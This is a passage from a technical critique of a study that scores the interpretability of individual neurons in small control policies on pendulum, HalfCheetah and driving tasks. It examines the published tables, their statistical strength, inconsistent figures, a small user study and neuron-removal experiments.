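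3. **Read along the rows.** One large entry suggests a neuron that carries one behaviour. If a row has several, check whether the labels overlap or divide up a continuous quantity before calling the neuron polysemantic.
4. **Read down the columns.** Several large entries mean that several neurons carry the same behaviour. If there are none, no single neuron carries it, but a group might. Training a simple classifier on all the neurons together will show whether the layer contains the behaviour at all.
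5. **Report the scores for each neuron beside its best-matching behaviour,** and give the layer's average only as a supplement.

Labels from outside the neurons can leave out a behaviour that a neuron follows cleanly. Computing the matrix a second time, with the decision paths as labels, would help find such omissions. A neuron that has a clear match among the paths but none among the outside labels may be following a behaviour missing from those labels. If a neuron instead has several large entries among the outside labels and a high modularity score only against the paths, its tree has probably turned a mixture into separate behaviours, as happened with 2A + B.

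## Scores measured on three control tasks

Wang and colleagues computed the three scores for six architectures on the pendulum, HalfCheetah and driving tasks. Within each task, they inspected the same number of neurons in every architecture.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 numbers | 17 numbers | camera image |
| Inspected neurons | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Outputs | torque at one joint | 6 joint torques | steering and speed |
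| Training | trial and error | trial and error | copying recorded controls |
| Published results | average of 5 runs, with spread | average of 5 runs, with spread | one value, no spread |

The driving policies learned from about 200,000 pairs of images and controls. Each test placed the car at a random point on the track and ran for 100 frames, or about ten seconds. Performance is the share of the path that the car covered without crashing.

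The networks have the same number of inspected neurons but different numbers of weights. The LSTM also stores two numbers for every cell, a hidden state and a cell state. On the pendulum that makes eight numbers, but the printed trees cover only four. If the scores cover the same four, a behaviour carried in the other four does not affect them.

### The results

The figures after ± are presumably standard deviations over the five runs. Lower variance is better. Pendulum rewards are negative, so values closer to 0 are better.

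| Pendulum | Variance | Gap | Modularity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0242 ± 0.005 | 0.301 ± 0.025 | 0.941 ± 0.014 | −489 ± 11 |
| GRU | 0.0329 ± 0.004 | 0.276 ± 0.062 | 0.910 ± 0.022 | −560 ± 114 |
| LSTM | 0.0216 ± 0.003 | 0.230 ± 0.024 | 0.936 ± 0.008 | −468 ± 25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0287 ± 0.007 | 0.306 ± 0.041 | 0.938 ± 0.017 | −534 ± 122 |
| CfC | 0.0272 ± 0.004 | 0.289 ± 0.111 | 0.907 ± 0.039 | −489 ± 8 |
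| NCP | 0.0240 ± 0.008 | 0.365 ± 0.052 | 0.955 ± 0.019 | −557 ± 117 |

| HalfCheetah | Variance | Gap | Modularity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0187 ± 0.002 | 0.182 ± 0.013 | 0.962 ± 0.008 | 5,187 ± 2,459 |
| GRU | 0.0259 ± 0.002 | 0.183 ± 0.022 | 0.971 ± 0.009 | 3,857 ± 1,449 |
| LSTM | 0.0108 ± 0.002 | 0.145 ± 0.025 | 0.960 ± 0.002 | 4,123 ± 1,751 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0210 ± 0.003 | 0.188 ± 0.029 | 0.970 ± 0.007 | 3,473 ± 1,735 |
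| CfC | 0.0234 ± 0.004 | 0.160 ± 0.019 | 0.963 ± 0.009 | 5,195 ± 2,293 |
| NCP | 0.0107 ± 0.001 | 0.216 ± 0.042 | 0.979 ± 0.005 | 5,823 ± 513 |

| Driving | Variance | Gap | Modularity | Share of path without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0124 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.0158 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.0172 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0151 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 0.42 |
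| CfC | 0.0191 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 0.99 |
| NCP | 0.0068 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 1.00 |

The NCP has the highest mutual information gap on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is consistently the best architecture for disentanglement, but the other two scores support this less well. The LSTM has the lowest variance on the pendulum, and both the LSTM and the GRU have higher modularity than the NCP in driving.

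### How firm is the NCP's lead?

On the pendulum, the NCP's gap exceeds the runner-up's by 0.059. With five runs each and the published spreads, the standard error of that difference is √((0.052² + 0.041²)/5) = 0.030, so the lead is about twice its standard error. On HalfCheetah, the lead is 0.028 and the standard error is 0.023. Neither result would be convincing alone, especially because the runner-up is the best of five competitors. The NCP's lead over the LSTM is much better supported, at more than three standard errors on both tasks.

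The agreement between tasks is better evidence. If the rankings were random and independent, the same architecture would come first on all three tasks only one time in 36. But a score biased towards the NCP would also produce this agreement, and the NCP's small trees on the pendulum and HalfCheetah may cause such a bias.

The driving task gives the strongest evidence of a real difference between architectures. The NCP's mutual information gap there is twice that of any other architecture, although the GRU has the smallest trees. However, the spread across driving runs is missing. The NCP's lead of 0.195 would be hard to attribute to chance if those runs varied about as much as its pendulum runs, but much less surprising if they varied as much as the CfC's. On the pendulum, assuming normal distributions, a single CfC run would have a larger gap than a single NCP run about one time in four.

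The pendulum variances of the LSTM, the NCP and the fully connected network are too close to rank, because they differ by at most 0.0026, which is less than the spread of any one of them. On HalfCheetah, the NCP and the LSTM have practically the same variance, well below that of the other four networks.

### The LSTM on HalfCheetah

On HalfCheetah, the LSTM has the lowest mutual information gap and one of the two lowest variances. Wang and colleagues suggest that its neurons respond steadily within each decision path, but that some responses do not identify a unique path. This would explain a low path accuracy, but the LSTM's is 0.53, the same as the fully connected network's and higher than the GRU's, ODE-RNN's and CfC's.

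The printed trees suggest instead that some neurons duplicate each other. The trees for four of the LSTM's ten neurons split on the angle of the front foot at nearly the same place, between −0.07 and 0.02 radians. Two of these trees also split at 0.35 and 0.39. If the four neurons' responses carry similar information, no single neuron will stand out for the paths that depend on this angle.

However, the NCP also has four near-duplicate neurons, which split on the angle of the back foot. Two of their trees have only two paths, whereas all four of the LSTM's have six, so the correction for overlap reduces the penalty for duplication more for the NCP. This may explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

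### Scores for policies that fail

The ODE-RNN covered only 42% of the driving path without a crash, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it failed to learn a good policy within the training limit. Its scores are still ordinary, with a higher mutual information gap than the fully connected network, which never crashed, and almost the same modularity as the NCP.

This is not necessarily a fault, because the scores measure readability, and an engineer may want to read a bad policy even more than a good one. But it makes architectures harder to compare, because a car that drifts and crashes passes through different states from one that stays in its lane, and its trees describe different behaviours.

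There is also some doubt about which scores belong to the failed policy. In the two tables of driving trees for the ODE-RNN and the CfC, each caption names one network and the label inside the table names the other. The numbers of paths match the captions, but the driving thresholds fit the inside labels better. In the table labelled ODE-RNN on the inside, one path applies only when the car is more than 0.72 m to one side of the lane centre, and another only when it is more than 0.92 m to the other side. Each path must cover at least a tenth of the time steps, so this car spent at least a fifth of its time more than 0.72 m from the centre.

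That sounds like the policy that failed. If so, the two architectures' path counts are swapped, and their scores may be too. The failed policy would then have the worst variance and modularity of the six, not middling ones. Or the CfC's car may have wandered widely but hardly ever crashed.

The pendulum results probably include failures as well. Training was meant to stop once a policy reached a reward of −500, but the GRU, the ODE-RNN and the NCP all average below that, with spreads above 110. Four runs near the target and one between about −750 and −790 would produce such figures, but so would other combinations. The architecture with the highest mutual information gap on the pendulum has the second-worst average reward. On HalfCheetah, by contrast, the NCP has the highest average reward and by far the smallest spread.

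### Changing the tree settings

Wang and colleagues recomputed the pendulum scores with other tree settings, which further tests the NCP's lead. The table compares the NCP's mutual information gap with the best among the other five architectures and gives the NCP's rank on modularity.

| Tree setting | NCP gap | Best other gap | NCP's lead | NCP modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (pruning 0.003, leaves 10%) | 0.365 | 0.306 (ODE-RNN) | 0.059 | 0.955 (1st) |
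| Pruning 0.001 | 0.340 | 0.289 (ODE-RNN) | 0.051 | 0.944 (4th) |
| Pruning 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.357 (CfC) | 0.010 | 0.959 (2nd) |
| Leaves at least 1% | 0.346 | 0.282 (fully connected) | 0.063 | 0.965 (2nd) |
| Leaves at least 20% | 0.343 | 0.380 (fully connected) | −0.037 | 0.930 (4th) |

The paper concludes that most of its measures give a consistent winner. On the mutual information gap, the NCP leads in four of the five settings, but its lead almost disappears with the heaviest pruning and reverses with the largest leaves, the two settings that make trees smaller. When each leaf must hold at least 20% of the samples, no tree can have more than five paths, so the architectures' trees must be closer in size, which would reduce any advantage the NCP gets from small trees.

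Architecture rankings by modularity are less stable. The GRU is the only architecture in the top three in every setting. The NCP falls to fourth in two settings, both times behind the GRU, the fully connected network and the ODE-RNN. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' description of modularity as slightly less robust but consistent in its top three architectures.

All these checks concern the pendulum. On HalfCheetah and driving, nobody has reported how the scores change with the tree settings.

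### Figures that disagree

The robustness tables include the default settings, so their default rows should repeat the main pendulum results. For variance and the gap they do. For modularity they match only for the NCP:

| Modularity, default settings | Fully connected | GRU | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CfC | NCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 0.9412 | 0.9096 | 0.9355 | 0.9376 | 0.9067 | 0.9551 |
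| Robustness table | 0.9471 | 0.9550 | 0.9402 | 0.9486 | 0.9116 | 0.9551 |

The most important change is the GRU's move from fifth place to second, only 0.0001 behind the NCP. The second set of pendulum figures therefore doesn't support calling the NCP more modular than the GRU. The 2022 version by Wang and colleagues already has the mismatch, and neither version explains it.

A change in how the modularity score was computed seems a more likely cause than new training runs or new rollouts, which would have changed the variance and the gap too. Five runs with four neurons each give 20 neurons, so a rise of 0.91 in the score of a single GRU neuron would account for the whole difference. Different treatment of a neuron that carries almost no information could cause such a rise.

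The robustness table lists a mutual information gap of 0.0284 for the fully connected network with the lightest pruning, which is probably a misprint for a value near 0.284. Between the lightest and default pruning, the other five architectures' gaps change by at most 0.035, but the fully connected network's gap would rise by 0.27 if 0.0284 were correct. The 2022 version has the same entry.

In the driving results, the fully connected network's mutual information gap and its logic conflict, an unrelated measure, are both 0.1354. The match may be chance, or one value may have been copied into the wrong table. If the gap is wrong, the fully connected network may not have the lowest gap in driving.

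Anyone repeating the experiments would also find conflicting stopping rules for the pendulum. The main text gives a target reward of −500, while the appendix gives 150 for the pendulum and −500 for HalfCheetah. A pendulum reward cannot be positive, so the appendix's pendulum figure must be wrong.

### How much of the modularity comes from the size of the pool?

Modularity ranges from 0.91 to 0.96 on the pendulum and from 0.96 to 0.98 on HalfCheetah. The score divides by K − 1, where K is the number of factors, which is about 20 for most pendulum networks and about 57 for most HalfCheetah networks. The higher scores on HalfCheetah therefore don't necessarily mean that its neurons are purer.

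Multiplying 1 minus the modularity by K − 1 undoes the division and gives the average total of a neuron's squared entries for the other paths, relative to its best match. A neuron's total is 0 if it carries information about only one path, and 1 if it carries equal information about two paths and none about the rest. The totals are approximate because the table uses the number of neurons times the average number of paths as an estimate of K.

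| Architecture | Pendulum: K | Total | HalfCheetah: K | Total | Driving: K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | 1.1 | 57 | 2.1 | 39 | 1.1 |
| GRU | 20 | 1.7 | 58 | 1.6 | 31 | 0.6 |
| LSTM | 19 | 1.2 | 56 | 2.2 | 34 | 0.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 20 | 1.2 | 60 | 1.8 | 42 | 1.0 |
| CfC | 19 | 1.7 | 59 | 2.2 | 44 | 1.4 |
| NCP | 14 | 0.6 | 39 | 0.8 | 33 | 0.7 |

From the pendulum to HalfCheetah, the total rises for every architecture except the GRU, and it rises for the GRU too if we use its modularity from the robustness table. The fully connected network's total nearly doubles, even though its modularity improves from 0.941 to 0.962. The higher scores on HalfCheetah therefore come from the larger pool of paths, not from neurons that mix behaviours less. The totals don't prove that HalfCheetah neurons mix more either, because a response can overlap with more paths in a larger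 pool.

The driving task has larger pools than the pendulum task, but most of its totals are also lower, so the larger pools account for only part of its higher modularity.

The NCP has the lowest total on the pendulum and HalfCheetah, even though its smaller pool lowers its modularity score. The number of paths in its trees could explain this. For an idealised clean neuron with equally common paths, the total is 0 for two paths, 1.1 for three, 2.2 for four and 3.2 for five. On the pendulum, the NCP averages at least 1.25 fewer paths per neuron than any other architecture, which is enough to produce its lower total without any difference in mixing.

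Larger layers may also have lower mutual information gaps. The five architectures other than the NCP average 0.28 with four neurons, 0.16 with eight and 0.17 with ten. But the tasks also differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of layer size, and the NCP's 0.39 with eight neurons does not fit the pattern.

### A layer of 128 neurons

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues apply the scores to a trained Decision Transformer that reaches a reward of about 10,000 on HalfCheetah, well above any of the small policies.

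| HalfCheetah | Variance | Gap | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 0.167 ± 0.088 | 0.981 ± 0.017 |
| Best small network (NCP) | 0.0107 ± 0.001 | 0.216 ± 0.042 | 0.979 ± 0.005 |
| Average of the six small networks | 0.018 | 0.179 | 0.968 |

The large model has better variance and modularity than every small network, but its mutual information gap is slightly below the small networks' average. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the method could extend to larger models. They do not explain what the spreads in the large model's scores measure, but the spreads cannot come from separate training runs because they used only one trained model.

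The modularity of 0.981 is much less impressive given the size of the pool. If each of the 128 trees splits at least once, K is at least 256 and the total is at least 0.019 × 255 = 4.8, more than twice the highest total among the small networks. With four paths per tree, the total would be 9.7. So the model with the highest modularity score on HalfCheetah probably has neurons that overlap with more paths than those of any small network, though many of these paths may be nearly identical.

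### Replication

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of these measurements, and no later study appears to have applied all three scores to other policies. The evidence on how the scores behave in trained policies so far comes from one team, which includes two inventors of the NCP. A replication could start with the pendulum, where training takes so little compute that many more than five runs are feasible. It would be most informative if it reported K and all three scores for each run.

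## Tests of whether the scores track understanding and control

Wang and colleagues tested whether networks with better scores are easier to understand by comparing the scores with the size of the extracted explanations and running a small study with people. They also removed neurons from a driving policy to test whether a neuron with a readable rule affects what the car does.

### How large an explanation is

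The measures of explanation size come from experiments with people. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave online participants lists of rules about which meals or medicines would suit an alien, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or judge whether a change in the facts would alter the answer. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, and 52 to 70 of each group passed the practice questions.

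Each additional rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, each additional term in a rule's conclusion about two seconds, and each newly defined concept about six. People also found the longer explanations harder to use. But none of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy before speed.

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into three yardsticks, for which smaller is better:

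- **Number of rules:** the decision paths per neuron.
- **Rule length:** the conditions per path.
- **New concepts:** the new symbols that the rules introduce. In the printed driving trees, this equals the number of different state variables that each neuron's tree uses.

Only the number of rules closely matches what Lage and colleagues varied. They lengthened the conclusions of rules because readers could scan the conditions quickly, whereas the measure of rule length used here counts conditions. Their new concepts were combinations of conditions that the reader had to learn, which is harder than reading a variable such as speed. The number of rules also has only a small effect. On the pendulum, the fully connected network has 1.55 more rules per neuron than the NCP, which would take a reader less than two extra seconds at one second per rule.

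The measures don't depend on whether a rule is true. The handwritten rules were correct by construction, but fewer than half of the conditions inferred from the pendulum NCP's responses hold. A neuron whose tree never splits gets the best possible values, because it has one rule, no conditions and no variables. Excluding the one such neuron in the driving NCP would raise the average number of rules from 4.12 to 4.57.

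### Correlations between scores and explanation size

A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues chose the signs so that a positive value means better scores go with smaller explanations.

| Task | Score | Number of rules | Rule length | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Variance | −0.146 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
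| Pendulum | Gap | 0.427 | 0.505 | 0.449 |
| Pendulum | Modularity | −0.114 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| HalfCheetah | Variance | 0.512 | 0.456 | 0.443 |
| HalfCheetah | Gap | 0.422 | 0.504 | 0.481 |
| HalfCheetah | Modularity | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| Driving | Variance | 0.371 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Driving | Gap | 0.657 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Driving | Modularity | 0.257 | 0.314 | 0.314 |

They conclude that the mutual information gap consistently agrees best with explanation size. The table mostly supports this, although variance agrees better with the number of rules on HalfCheetah. They also conclude that agreement improves as tasks become more complex. However, the gap's agreement does not improve from the pendulum to HalfCheetah, and the higher values in driving are based on very little data.

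The driving values can be recalculated from the published results, which contain one number per architecture. For the gap and the number of rules, the ranks are:

| | NCP | LSTM | GRU | ODE-RNN | CfC | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by gap, highest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank by number of rules, fewest first | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

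The squared rank differences add up to 12. For six items without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 12/(6 × 35) = 0.657, which matches the published value. With six points, a correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and none of the driving values reaches that. A random ordering would reach 0.771 or more about one time in 20.

The same calculation reproduces the published driving correlations for variance but not those for modularity. For modularity, the printed scores give correlations of 0.771, 0.829 and 0.829, higher than the mutual information gap's on all three yardsticks. The published correlations of 0.257, 0.314 and 0.314 would be correct if the NCP ranked last on modularity, but its printed score of 0.977 ranks it third. The 2022 version by Wang and colleagues also gives 0.977. Either the correlations were calculated with a different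 score for the NCP or the printed score is wrong. If the printed score is right, the gap did not correlate best with explanation size in driving.

### One architecture may account for much of the agreement

The published correlations for the pendulum and HalfCheetah can't be reproduced from the printed averages. For the mutual information gap, those averages give correlations of 0.17, 0.77 and 0.55 on the pendulum and 0.03, 0.35 and 0.26 on HalfCheetah. The published correlations probably use the 30 individual training runs for each task. If so, the significance threshold would be about 0.36 for independent points, and the gap would have published correlations above it on both tasks.

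But five runs of the same architecture are not independent evidence about how a score relates to explanation size. Suppose the NCP's five runs had the five highest gaps and the five smallest explanations, and the other 25 runs showed no relationship at all. On both measures, the NCP's runs would have an average rank of 3 and the others an average rank of 18, compared with 15.5 overall. The expected correlation would then be

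(5 × 12.5² + 25 × 2.5²)/2,247.5 = 0.42,

where 2,247.5 is the sum of squared deviations for the ranks 1 to 30. So one unusual architecture could produce a correlation close to the published ones. The published spreads suggest that the NCP's runs didn't all have the highest gaps, so the other networks probably contribute something. Repeating the calculation without the NCP would show how much. In driving, the gap's correlations are still 0.60, 0.80 and 0.80 without it, though five points are even weaker evidence than six.

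The scores and the measures they are tested against come from the same trees, so they can agree without any connection to human understanding. Smaller trees shorten the explanation and can also raise the calibrated gap. Larger trees lower the variance but lengthen the explanation, which biases the two towards disagreement and may be why variance shows almost no agreement on the pendulum. A fairer test would compute the gap from behaviour labels that don't come from the neurons and compare it with how well people understand the policy.

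### Ten people guess the steering

Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in driving. Ten people saw the car's camera image with the rules inferred from the neurons' responses, and chose between the policy's actual steering angle and a random angle in the opposite direction. They could also answer that they didn't know, and tick a box if the rules didn't help. Satisfaction is the share of questions for which they left the box empty.

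| Rules from | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.648 ± 0.065 | 0.971 ± 0.078 |
| Other architectures | 0.603 ± 0.053 | 0.814 ± 0.021 |

Each group of rules had 62 questions, so the difference in accuracy is about three questions per person. The full questionnaire had 144 questions, and the paper doesn't explain the other 20. If the spreads are standard deviations across the ten people, and the two groups are treated as independent, the difference is 0.045 with a standard error of about 0.026, which is suggestive but not convincing. The difference in satisfaction is much clearer.

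Wang and colleagues take accuracy above 0.5 as evidence that the rules were useful. But the participants also saw the road, and anyone who sees it bend left can guess that the car will steer left. The study had no condition with the image alone, so the rules may have helped, made no difference or misled people. They also report a positive correlation between satisfaction and accuracy, but they base it on two pairs of averages, and a straight line fits any two points exactly.

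The study doesn't show which score predicts understanding either, because it groups all the other architectures together. The NCP has the best variance and the highest gap in driving, so the result fits both scores. The result could also have nothing to do with the rules. If some questions came from the ODE-RNN, which often crashed, its steering may have been harder to guess. The questionnaire recorded response times too, but the paper doesn't report them, even though Lage and colleagues found their clear effects in speed.

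### Measuring interpretability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measures that don't need human raters. They aimed to estimate "simulatability", which is how easily a person could work through a policy's calculations. They measured two things:

- **Time per action,** as a stand-in for the effort of working out one decision.
- **Program size in bytes,** as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

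Before measuring, they rewrote each policy as plain Python code with every calculation written out separately, a step they call unfolding. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same scores regardless of how many parameters they had, which contradicts user studies.

The two measures, time and size, can rank policies differently. Decision trees did better than neural networks on time, because computing an action means following only one path through the tree. On size, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues consider both results consistent with earlier research on human understanding. Their more interpretable networks also took less time to verify formally, which means proving that the network never chooses certain actions in certain states. They ran no user study of their own, so their support from human data is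 indirect.

These measures avoid the circularity of extracting behaviours from the neurons being scored, but they can't be used to tell whether a neuron encodes one behaviour. The fully connected pendulum network has 30 + 40 + 4 = 74 connection weights, and its unfolded program would have almost the same size and speed whether its four inspected neurons each encoded one behaviour or all mixed several. The NCP might score badly on time because its neurons follow differential equations that usually take several numerical steps to solve for each action. Kohler and colleagues did not test sparse networks, so this is a guess.

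### Removing neurons from the driving policy

The scores and other measures so far describe what a neuron responds to or how hard a policy is to interpret. Removing a neuron tests whether the policy needs it. Wang and colleagues removed the eight command neurons in the driving NCP one at a time. With all eight in place, the car covers the whole path without crashing.

| Neuron removed | State variables in its tree | Paths | Share of path without a crash |
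|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heading, heading error | 6 | 0.24 |
| 1 | heading error | 2 | 0.07 |
| 2 | heading, heading error | 4 | 0.09 |
| 3 | speed, sideways position | 6 | 1.00 |
| 4 | speed | 4 | 0.969 |
| 5 | sideways position, speed, heading error | 5 | 0.29 |
| 6 | heading, speed, heading error, sideways position | 5 | 0.03 |
| 7 | none | 1 | 1.00 |

Neurons 1 and 4 each follow a single variable, the simple kind of rule an engineer would want. But the car covers only 7% of the path without neuron 1, and still covers 97% without neuron 4. Removing neuron 6 does the most damage, even though its tree uses four variables. How cleanly a neuron encodes something therefore doesn't show how much the policy depends on it.

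The readable rules helped predict which neurons mattered. Wang and colleagues suspected from the trees that neurons 3, 4 and 7 had little influence, since keeping to a lane depends less on speed than on the car's position and direction. Removing these three neurons did the least damage. If they were chosen before testing, the chance of picking the same three at random was 1 in 56. This is probably the best evidence that the extracted rules are useful, although it comes from a single network and from a person reading the rules rather than from the scores.

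### Why mutual information cannot show influence

The three scores use neuron responses and states but not the weights that connect the inspected neurons to the output. A neuron could track speed perfectly and have outgoing weights of 0. These weights would not reduce the information its responses carry about speed, but removing the neuron would leave the output unchanged.

In the earlier pendulum example, the torque is 1 − (A + B), where A means right of upright and B means turning clockwise. Suppose one neuron encodes A and two others encode B. If only A and B count as behaviours, the original gap for B is 0 because the two neurons carry the same information. But if the output uses only one of them, replacing that neuron's response with its average of 0.5 changes the torque by 0.5 at every time step, while replacing the other's has no effect. The intervention therefore identifies which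 neuron controls the response to B, although both have the same information scores.

A neuron can also score low even though the policy depends on it. In the Pong policy, neuron 54 carried almost no information about which action the agent took, but switching it off greatly reduced the agent's game score.

### What removal can miss

A neuron can look unimportant in a removal test if another neuron performs the same function. Neurons 3 and 4 both follow speed, so either may compensate for the other. Wang and colleagues plotted the car's sideways error with neurons 3 and 7 removed, but they report no test with both 3 and 4 removed. Without that test, we can't rule out that the policy needs information about speed.

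The performance measure could also miss an effect. The policy controls both steering and speed, and its settings appear to give each output neuron only four incoming connections, so at least four of the eight command neurons would have no direct connection to steering. If neurons 3 and 4 mainly affect speed, removing them might change how fast the car goes without making it crash. A neuron may also matter only in rare situations that the 100 test runs did not include.

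A large drop in performance can also be misleading. Suppose a neuron always outputs 0.8 and feeds the steering with a weight of 0.5, so it adds a constant 0.4. Setting its output to 0 would shift every steering command by 0.4 and could push the car off the road, even though a constant output carries no information. Holding the neuron at its average would change nothing. The paper doesn't explain whether "removing" a neuron means setting it to 0, holding it at a fixed value or cutting its connections, so some of the performance drop may come from such shifts.

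Replacing a neuron's response with one recorded at another time avoids this problem, because the replacement stays within the neuron's usual range. Comparing the change in steering across behaviours would also show when the policy uses the neuron, which a single crash rate doesn't show. In the NCP, intervening on one command neuron also changes the neurons it feeds, so an engineer should record the intervention's immediate effect on the output separately from the effects that build up over later steps.

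### Rewards after the two "failure" branches

For HalfCheetah, the evidence about single neurons is only correlational. Wang and colleagues used the response of command neuron 3 to find the time steps on its "early touchdown" and "forward flipping" branches. For example, they counted a response of −0.914 or lower as "forward flipping". In the earlier table of rewards, progress one step after early touchdown is 0.83 lower than after all other steps. After forward flipping, it is 1.79 higher at first and 1.67 lower by the fourth step.

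They interpret the first drop as the runner braking when its foot lands too early. They say flipping first carries the body forward and then leaves it in a bad position. But they do not discuss the fourth step after early touchdown, when progress is 0.92 above the comparison. These alternating gains and losses also fit an ordinary bounding gait, and the large share of time steps in these two branches had already suggested such a gait.

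The differences show that the neuron's response helps predict progress over the next few steps, but not that the neuron causes a flip or that the policy uses it to recover from one. To test for causation, an engineer could start the simulator twice from the same state in a normal stride, force the neuron's response below −0.914 in one run and leave it alone in the other. If the neuron triggers the motion, the two runs should diverge as its label predicts. If both continue with the same stride, the neuron is more likely to be following the gait than controlling it.
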